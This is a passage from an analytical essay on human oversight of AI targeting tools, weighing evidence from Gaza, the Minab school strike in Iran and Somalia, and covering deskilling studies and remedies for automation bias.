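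To prevent the problem, Wood and Rebera propose that a commander should use an opaque system only when doing without it would exhaust the judgement needed for later decisions. They regard judgement as a limited resource that people use up during the day and recover with rest. They imagine a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. Someone who delegated tasks to a machine should finish the day close to 0, and if they have plenty left, they delegated too much.

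Under this rule, people would get as much practice as they could handle. A reviewer who can judge 40 cases well in a shift would judge 40, whether the list held 60 or 600. Wood and Rebera admit that people may still lose the skill for one kind of task if they always hand it over first. They know of no sure way to prevent this and hope that self-reflection will help.

The rule would be difficult to follow in a targeting cell. Reviewers there do not usually choose whether to use the software, because it produced the list they are reviewing. A long enough list would also keep them always close to exhaustion, so the exception would become normal. A reviewer who has almost no judgement left at the end of a shift would struggle to deal with a surprise.

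Güneysu adds two cases from real wars. The first is American signature strikes, in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because their behaviour matched a pattern linked to militants. Several people usually watched the video, some of them from other places, where a dominant colleague's misreading should have influenced them less, but the crews still struck weddings and other peaceful gatherings. The second is from Gaza, where some Israeli soldiers mocked the dead and the bereaved. Güneysu sees this as an early form of moral deskilling.

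Neither case shows that anyone lost a skill. The signature strikes show that several human observers can fail together, but not that the same people would have judged better before they worked with pattern-matching software. Mocking the dead seems to be a failure of decency and discipline, and a soldier can do it while knowing that it is wrong. Similar behaviour also happens without AI. Many of the American soldiers surveyed in Iraq in 2006 reported insulting or cursing noncombatants to their faces. Güneysu himself points to other causes in Gaza, including the army's culture and its rules of engagement, and says that more research is needed on how much of the dehumanisation comes from machines.

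### What happened when doctors worked with AI

Güneysu also answers the charge of speculation by arguing that other occupations, including nursing, have already lost skills to automation. Some of the best measurements of this loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around a suspicious spot during the examination, much as targeting software draws one around a vehicle.

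In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had begun using AI software to help find adenomas. They measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma without the software. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers' conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

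Examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients or working conditions may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

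| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained more than a year's practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

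Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using the software. They also mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking it, which could explain how a habit of searching weakens. If the loss does persist only while the software is in use, that would still be a bad sign for targeting, because armed forces do not plan to switch the software off.

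AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with detection software did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But they studied only six doctors, using past records, so differences between the doctors could account for much of the result.

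Finding a polyp is an imperfect stand-in for judging a strike. A laboratory can examine the tissue and confirm that the doctor was right, but no such test exists for proportionality. Refusing a target may also take courage, which looking for polyps does not. And people practise moral judgement outside work, as parents, friends and neighbours, whereas doctors rarely look for polyps except at work. The medical results therefore bear mainly on noticing, the first part of a reviewer's moral work. For example, an analyst who has learned to look straight at the box may miss a child at the edge of the picture. The results provide much less evidence about how reviewers weigh the child's life, and almost none about whether they refuse a target.

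### Measuring moral skill

Researchers have measured several things close to moral deskilling. The Australian experiment tested whether cadets shot when they should have held fire, but only in one session. The American surveys in Iraq recorded how soldiers said they had behaved, but behaviour depends on anger and leadership as well as moral skill. Studies of sleep loss have measured whether people notice that a decision raises a moral issue, so at least that part of moral skill is measurable. To test for deskilling, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare those who work with a machine with those who don't.

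A suitable study could randomly assign trainee analysts to three groups for a year. The first would review nominations from software at the pace the software allows. The second would review the same kinds of cases from raw pictures and reports, with no labels or scores. The third would use the software but handle no more cases than the second group, to separate the effect of the software from the effect of hurrying.

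Everyone would take the same tests without software at the start, after six months and after a year. A final test six months after the software was removed would show whether any loss was temporary. Some test pictures would contain details that should make a reviewer hesitate, such as school bags by a door or a man carrying a wounded person. Others would contain details that are just as easy to see but morally unimportant, such as a missing wheel. Analysts who began to miss both kinds would be losing visual attention, while those who missed only the first kind would be losing moral attention. To detect a fall from 70% to 60% in how often people notice such details, the researchers would need about 360 people in each group if each person judged one picture, and fewer if each judged several.

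Researchers could test how well trainees weigh moral considerations, even without a correct answer to score against, by giving them pairs of cases that differ in one fact. A trainee with good judgement should answer differently if a building holds twenty people instead of two, but not if only the colour of its roof changes. Researchers could also test whether trainees refuse under pressure by having an actor, playing a senior officer, press each one to approve a plainly unlawful strike.

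The study could also help decide between Vallor and Hovd. Some questions would be about civilian life, such as whether to report a colleague's dangerous mistake. If software users became worse at judging strikes but not at answering the civilian questions, the skill would be more specialised than Hovd believes. The researchers could also place some trainees in teams with a daily quota of approvals. If people who did well alone stopped objecting in those teams, the fault would lie more with the institution than with their character.

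Even this study would be limited by its use of simulation. Vallor thinks simulations probably lack the moral gravity needed to build real virtue, and they may be no better at measuring it. A trainee who refuses an actor playing a colonel might still give way to a real one.

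## What do Gaza, Iran and Somalia show about review in practice?

Real strikes ought to show how people review targets when a real colonel, rather than an actor, presses for approval and refusing could have consequences for them. But nobody plants known errors among real targets, and armed forces keep most of the files secret. Outsiders know about review in Gaza, Iran and Somalia from official statements, satellite images, casualty records and anonymous officers.

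### Gaza: a list of 37,000 names

The Israeli military has publicly promoted some of its targeting software. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the software had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts used to find 50 a year. That November, the military's website described Gospel, which recommends buildings for attack, as a way to produce targets quickly. The stated aim was a complete match between the software's recommendation and an analyst's own identification. Such a match would show that the software agrees with analysts' independent judgement only if they made up their minds before seeing the recommendation, since analysts who saw it first could produce the same match by approving everything.

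The evidence for the claims about Lavender, which rates people, is weaker. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters in the first weeks of the war. Staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct, they said, and commanders then let units rely on the list without asking why the software had picked anyone.

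These officers also reported the 20-second checks, which mostly made sure that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The check could reveal that a fighter had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to his brother. One officer reported adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is close to Arkin's case for unemotional machines, and the comparison between software and a grieving soldier may be fair, but it doesn't explain why no calmer colleague checked both against the raw intelligence.

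An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14% through chance alone. A bigger problem is that the staff who checked the sample may have defined a correct answer too loosely. One source told +972 that the people who trained the software had included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry in the training data, though the source did not consider them fighters. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a policeman on the list as correctly identified.

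Gaza's population gives another reason to doubt the error rate. About 2.2 million people lived there, so the software would have to misjudge fewer than one civilian in 500 to list only 3,700 wrongly. Even if it considered only adult men, roughly half a million people, it would have to classify more than 99% of the civilians correctly. Software might be that accurate, but a broad definition of "fighter" would produce the same figure more easily. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 Israel attacked, so we can't use the error rate to calculate the number of mistaken killings.

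The Israeli military disputes most of this. It says that it does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that Lavender is not a list of people its forces may attack. Its stated procedures require both the independent check on each target and a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

A lecture that The Guardian reported in April 2024 is hard to reconcile with the denial about prediction. In the lecture, given in February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described software that started from known members of an armed group, ranked other people by how closely they resembled those members, and applied a threshold. He said that the military had used it during the fighting in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the decisions. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had a tool of this kind, but it can't show how carefully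 anyone checked such a tool's output in the next war.

### Were the reviewers careless, or following orders?

The officers described an instruction to treat the list as settled, so a 20-second check may reflect that instruction rather than automation bias. As with the Patriot crews, the organisation had decided how far to trust the machine. That would also explain how Israeli personnel could be wary of AI nominations in an experiment and yet, if the officers' accounts are accurate, approve them in seconds during a war.

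In December 2024, Patrick Kingsley, Natan Odenheimer and colleagues at The New York Times published an investigation that put more weight on command policy than on hasty reviewers. They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and read dozens of military records. Their main finding was that an order issued on the afternoon of 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each, including strikes on low-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, officers had rarely been allowed to endanger ten. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

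The sources in the +972 report gave a similar limit, 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter, and said that forces often struck such men at home. Suppose an army attacks ten men on a list like Lavender's, one of whom is there by mistake, and its rules allow 15 bystander deaths in each attack, or 150 in total. A perfect reviewer would remove the wrongly listed man, sparing him and up to 15 people around him. But the other nine strikes could still kill 135 bystanders, so the review would reduce the possible civilian deaths by only about a tenth.

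These figures are upper limits, not a count of what happened, but they suggest that checking each name for longer would have saved far fewer people than allowing fewer civilian deaths. The two explanations also overlap, because the same commanders decided how many civilian deaths to allow and how much checking was enough. A reviewer had little chance to correct either decision.

### More than a thousand targets in a day

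The American strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared the target list beforehand, so this figure is the pace of attack, not the time reviewers had for each target. But the New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the collapse of diplomatic talks left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

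Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials described using Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. According to techyes, an official told the journalist Katrina Manson that American forces hit fewer than 100 targets a day before they had this technology. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), has said that people kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

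Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that staff used to need hours to compile a list of proposed targets and assess how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The time saved went to more targets because the order was for an overwhelming first day.

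### How a school stayed on the list

The first day's targets included the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Most public information about the American side comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Commercial satellite images support the earlier part of their account.

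| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | New walls and entrances separated the school from the base | Commercial satellite pictures |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings were visible from above | Commercial satellite pictures |
| 2019 | An American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool with no link to the main targeting database | Anonymous officials |
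| Before the attack | The site entered Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and became a recommended target for the first day | Anonymous officials |
| Before the attack | The target passed through the later stages of review, but no civilian-harm specialist looked at it | Anonymous officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds | Officials, journalists and UN investigators |

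Seven years before the attack, an analyst noted that the site had changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports that the tool holding the note was not connected to the official database that staff use to develop targets. A reviewer could therefore have studied the target's file carefully without finding the note.

A reviewer who looked at a recent satellite picture might have seen the playground and questioned whether the site was a naval facility. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military label stayed high as the target moved through the process. That process normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. If they all relied on the same database entry, as may have happened on the Vincennes, their agreement gave almost no further evidence that the label was correct.

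Civilian-harm teams might have asked different questions, because they map the people and buildings around a target, estimate who will be there and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to civilians. The Pentagon expanded these teams after the 2021 Kabul strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, and people with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that staff numbers across several teams had fallen by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

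Nobody from that team examined the school, partly because of staff shortages. The officials said that commanders had also decided to leave the team out of planning and operations. Its review had become routine but was never compulsory. Nobody knows whether a review would have saved the school. The team would probably have noticed the school if it had started with a map of schools, since the school was operating openly. But if it had started from the military database, it might have mapped the civilians around the "base" and missed those inside it.

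### What did the staff expect Maven to catch?

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. They said some expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. If that is why nobody checked the age of the Minab file, the lapse was an omission error, because Maven never flagged the problem.

The false label came from an old entry that people had made in a military database, and Maven passed it on, so this would not have been a commission error in the usual sense. The staff's mistake would have been to take the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the file was current. Participants in Parasuraman's cockpit experiment made a similar mistake when a green "OK" light stayed on above a faulty dial.

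The lack of a warning should reassure a reviewer only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target files are badly out of date. If the software catches 80% of them, four remain among the 984 files without a warning, and a reviewer can reasonably feel much safer about each of those files. If the software doesn't check the age of its sources, all 20 remain. A reviewer who opens one of them will see no warning, just as if the software had checked the file and found nothing, and a reviewer who assumes it did check will put the risk at about a fifth of its true size.

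A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government remains mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often come to a different understanding of what the tools do. The company's statement is compatible with the officials' account, because the software may have done everything the contract required while some users relied on a check that nobody had promised them.

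The evidence for an omission error at Minab is still weak. Bloomberg's sources couldn't explain why personnel had this expectation, and they didn't say that the people who had it were the ones who reviewed the school. Nobody knows whether those reviewers would have looked at the satellite picture without it. Hurry could also explain the failure, as could confidence in the database, since people seldom look for mistakes in a record they believe. Palantir has since added a check of the underlying intelligence to Maven, which suggests that the system lacked one before, but not that its absence caused this strike.

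### Old data, people or software?

No public evidence supports the idea, often raised in early coverage of the strike, that Claude, the language model inside Maven, invented the target. "A chatbot did not kill those children," the technology historian Kevin Baker wrote in a Guardian essay quoted by techyes. Baker blames the people who failed to update a database and others who built a very fast system around it. The New Indian Express also notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

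This reading has a lot in its favour. NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without using AI. The label on the Minab compound was wrong before Maven became central to American targeting, and a slower staff working from the same database could have approved the same strike.

But the argument shows only that the software didn't create the error, not whether the error would have mattered in a slower war. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list, so the compound might have been attacked on the first day anyway. But if the staff could have prepared only 100 targets, a site of minor importance might not have made the list, and somebody might have commissioned a new picture of it before it was added later. Outsiders can't say which is more likely without knowing where the site ranked among the thousand targets.

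The harshest official judgement comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, an expert panel that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022. In September 2026 it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missed shot at the neighbouring base. The mission also found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

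The mission attributes at least 178 civilian deaths to this strike and one on a sports complex in Lamerd. Centcom denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The mission counted 22 deaths at Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 at Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 deaths and that an independent count was 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported at the time that the American government had not confirmed a death toll.

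According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. Staff misled by the stale label into believing that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard would have found that intelligence quite plausible. They would have wanted much more information if they had known it was a school.

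The mission considers the failure worse than negligence. It says the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* similarly argues that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of recklessness.

That is hard to reconcile with reviewers who were confident in the military label, because a person who believes a building is a naval base is not knowingly risking a strike on a school. The two accounts may be about different people. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, and senior commanders knew they were rushing a thousand targets through review with most of the civilian-harm staff gone. An officer approving one file might have known neither. A finding about what "the United States" knew can therefore be correct without showing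 that any particular reviewer was reckless.

The mission also had to work without the American files. According to Shalev, its investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, citing what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism at the Human Rights Council. The department's response didn't address what the reviewers checked.

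The Pentagon's own investigation of the Iran school strike could show more. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Centcom would lead it, and officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the first of several demands from Congress to see the results. By mid-October the report had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest and had set no release date, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. An official said only that the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress were considering defence bills that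 would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

Until then, the account of over-reliance on AI depends on officials who helped investigate their own department and said they could share only part of what they found. They may be right, but blaming software can also help an organisation avoid discussing its orders and staff cuts. These officials criticised the orders and cuts too, which makes their account somewhat more believable.

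### Somalia before and after Maven

Gaza and Minab drew attention because so many people died, so a study of every recorded strike over several years would be a better guide to whether software makes targeting safer. Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, attempted one with early data from Somalia. The study, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), also appeared in a version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, because Manson reports that Maven's image-recognition software reached an American base in Somalia that month. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

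| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect more strikes and about 19 reflect deadlier ones. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but with numbers that small, chance could easily produce a difference of six percentage points.

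The study also identifies causes besides Maven. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required forces there to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that American forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet each strike.

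Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths without AI. The dates also make it hard to separate the effect of the looser rules from Maven's, because the two years "before Maven" include about eight months under those rules. A monthly count of strikes would help a little. A rise that began in the spring of 2017 would more likely be due to the new rules, while a rise that began only the following year would make Maven a more plausible cause.

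A before-and-after comparison can mislead because it counts every death in the second period as a death after the arrival of AI, whatever the cause. On 1 April 2018, for example, an American drone strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, after they accepted a lift in a pickup truck. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes a Pentagon inquiry which found that the team watching the video had mistaken the woman and child for one adult man. The team had logged who got in and out of the truck and where they walked. The published account of the mistake describes confused people, some of them inexperienced, working under loosened rules.

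It isn't even clear how much the second period involved AI. Lawfare reports that special forces in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it. How long it stayed disconnected is unknown, but during that time it could not have affected civilian harm. If the forces had kept using it, they would have had good reason to check its output. Manson's book, which Bot Mutiny cites, puts the early models' detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

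The counts depend on which strikes researchers treat as American. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate in Somalia. A broad definition helps researchers catch secret American strikes but may also lead them to blame the United States for another country's. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates at least 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The new study counts at least 104 in only four of those years, so it must have included less certain cases or newer records.

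The page also says that another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, so recording methods may have changed partway through the second period. Public attention also grew, and when more people look for victims, they usually find more. In March 2019, Amnesty International published evidence of 14 civilian deaths in just five strikes, while the American military was still claiming to have killed no civilians.

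The study supports a narrower conclusion, that these records contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they don't refute it either. If careful use of the software had prevented ten deaths while the new rules caused 60, the total would still have risen. Somalia may also be a poor guide to other wars. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts.

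The study's most specific example comes from Syria, where American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in October 2019. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm labourer called Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review.

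Maven seems to have been right that there was a vehicle, but the commander had to judge whether the people in it were a threat. Without the detection, the commander would have had no decision to make, and the three men might have driven past unnoticed. If they had been fighters coming to defend the compound, the same alert could have saved American lives. When software finds more objects, people have to make more of these judgements, often with little time and no better evidence about who is inside.

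Researchers could test whether software makes review safer by comparing strikes made with and without it, under the same rules and in the same place. They would need to know which strikes involved the software, what it recommended and what the reviewers checked. Officials have rarely disclosed even which strikes involved it. According to Airwars, the first public statement about its use in individual strikes came in February 2024, when Centcom's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to find targets in Iraq and Syria. In March 2026 the American military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, which, if true, means that the Pentagon could not make the comparison either.

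## What helps reviewers catch a wrong assessment?

The Pentagon can't compare strikes made with and without AI, so the evidence on how to improve review comes mostly from flight simulators, hospitals and online experiments. Some remedies have been tested in several experiments, while others are supported by little more than a good argument. The remedies also address different failures. A course on automation bias might help an analyst who trusts labels too readily, but it won't help one whose file is missing the latest satellite picture.

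### Training on what the system gets wrong

A reviewer who doesn't know that the model confuses drilling rigs with launchers has no special reason to check the repair yard more closely. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards so that users understand a system's limits. Their main example is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company can change overnight, giving drivers only written notes. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system later trusted less capable ones. Targeting staff could make the same mistake when a model is moved to a new province where it performs less well, and a certificate earned on last year's model may be poor evidence that a reviewer understands the current one's limits.

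Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, tested training in simulated flights. Teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors (following a wrong prompt) but not their omission errors (missing a problem because no prompt appeared). People can learn to question a label on the screen, but when a warning fails to appear, nothing prompts them to check.

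Experiencing an aid's failures seems to help reviewers more than being told about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees experience failures of a diagnostic aid and told others only that it could fail. The trainees who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Training for reviewers should therefore include wrong target nominations that look convincing.

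Such training takes staff away from their work, and it can make them distrust the software too much. The Australian cadets stopped trusting their software after one visible mistake, and a reviewer who does the same may also ignore a correct warning about a clinic. Showing trainees how often the model makes each kind of mistake should be less likely to cause this than showing them a few spectacular failures.

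### Deciding before seeing the label

Reviewers can avoid anchoring on a machine's label by recording their own view first. For example, an analyst looks at an unmarked picture of a yard, writes "launcher or drilling rig, even odds", and only then sees the software's label, "rocket launcher, 0.84". The written record also shows whether the analyst and the software independently reached the same conclusion.

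In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

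Committing to an answer first doesn't help much when people can't go back to the evidence. Holbrook's participants gave their own answers first and still usually deferred to the robot. The method therefore suits pictures better than a score of 76 that software calculated from thousands of phone calls, because an analyst can hardly form a first view of such a score.

If an unaided review takes three minutes, 1,000 nominations need 50 extra hours of work. A force without that time could hide the AI's labels on a random tenth of cases, which would take five hours. The other cases would get no protection, but reviewers would stay in practice and their superiors would have a regular sample of independent judgements.

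### Why a good explanation can mislead

Explanations can reduce a reviewer's doubts about a wrong label, although they are meant to help people tell good advice from bad. For the repair yard, the software might highlight the long tubes and heavy wheels that led to the label "rocket launcher", but a drilling rig has those too. The highlights can look just as neat when the label is wrong.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that explanations don't consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and that they made automation bias worse in some experiments, such as one by Vered and colleagues (2023).

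An average score can hide this harm. Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations approved (of 900) | 630 | 765 |
| Wrong nominations approved (of 100) | 30 | 45 |
| Correct decisions overall | 70% | 82% |

In this invented case, explanations make reviewers more accurate overall because the reviewers reject fewer real targets, but they also lead to 15 more strikes on the wrong target. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* lost their extra distrust of the machine when they received more detailed information. The study included no planted mistakes, so nobody can tell whether this change was an improvement.

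Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze. For the yard, pictures of a launcher and a drilling rig taken from the same angle would probably help more than highlighted tubes. For the owner, a list of the ten calls that raised his score the most would let an analyst see that six were about broken trucks.

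### Asking for reasons against the target

The way a system presents advice affects how readily people follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots facing a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Designers can also present advice in ways that make people stop and think.

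A "reflection machine" is software that prompts the reviewer with questions about a recommendation, such as what else the long vehicle could be, or what the analyst would expect to see in a yard that repaired drilling rigs. A "defeater" is a displayed reason to doubt the recommendation. It can undercut the evidence (the picture is nine days old) or rebut the conclusion (a drilling company rents the yard). Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias. In targeting, though, a warning about old data may be just as valuable, because a rebuttal requires contrary evidence that nobody may have collected.

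The case for both tools is mainly philosophical, but a related experiment supports making people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people with designs that made them wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or decide before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did. Participants rated the most helpful designs worst, so a force that chose software by user ratings might reject the more effective design.

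Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines don't suit decisions that people have to make in seconds, and that answering the questions can become a routine. An analyst might be pasting in the same sentence by the fortieth nomination of a shift. To prevent this, they suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on the previous answer. Too many defeaters can also overload people, who then ignore them all. And a question can draw attention to the wrong doubt, so an analyst explaining why the vehicle isn't a crane may forget the family above the workshop.

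### Checking the data behind a target

The Minab file contained an old label that reviewers had no obvious reason to question. A date beside each fact would have helped, especially if it showed when someone last confirmed the building's use and not just when someone last opened the file. Reviewers also need to see where sources overlap. If the yard owner's score and the yard's ranking both depend on the same phone, the screen should show that the two findings share a source.

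Some of this technology existed before the war with Iran. The Asser Institute writes that platforms of this kind have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. That helps explain why some staff expected Maven to warn them, although it doesn't show that anyone had switched such a function on. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches for civilian buildings near a target. It always checks the global no-strike list, which can be out of date, and users choose the search radius and any other sources. With a radius of 200 metres, the tool would miss a clinic 250 metres away, and it would miss a closer school if none of its sources listed it.

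After Minab, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and disqualifying facts. The Los Angeles Times quotes one unnamed person familiar with the work, who said the function had caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody has published how many it missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, says Maven received dozens of changes, including help in judging whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

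According to the same summary, Maven still can't correct the military's master databases. If an analyst drops a target because of Maven's warning but nobody updates the original record, the wrong label can return in the next war plan. The 2019 note about the Minab school failed for a similar reason.

Automatic checks take less staff time than human ones. If software catches 16 of 20 outdated files among 1,000 but also flags 98 sound ones, staff can investigate all 114 warnings in 19 hours, at ten minutes each. But six out of seven warnings are false alarms, so people may start to dismiss them. Kahn and colleagues describe a driver who ignored repeated alerts that he should keep his hands on the wheel before a fatal Tesla crash in 2016.

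The screen could list the checks the software did and didn't make, for example "no-strike list: checked; satellite pictures since 2018: not checked", so that reviewers don't read too much into the lack of a warning.

### A second reviewer

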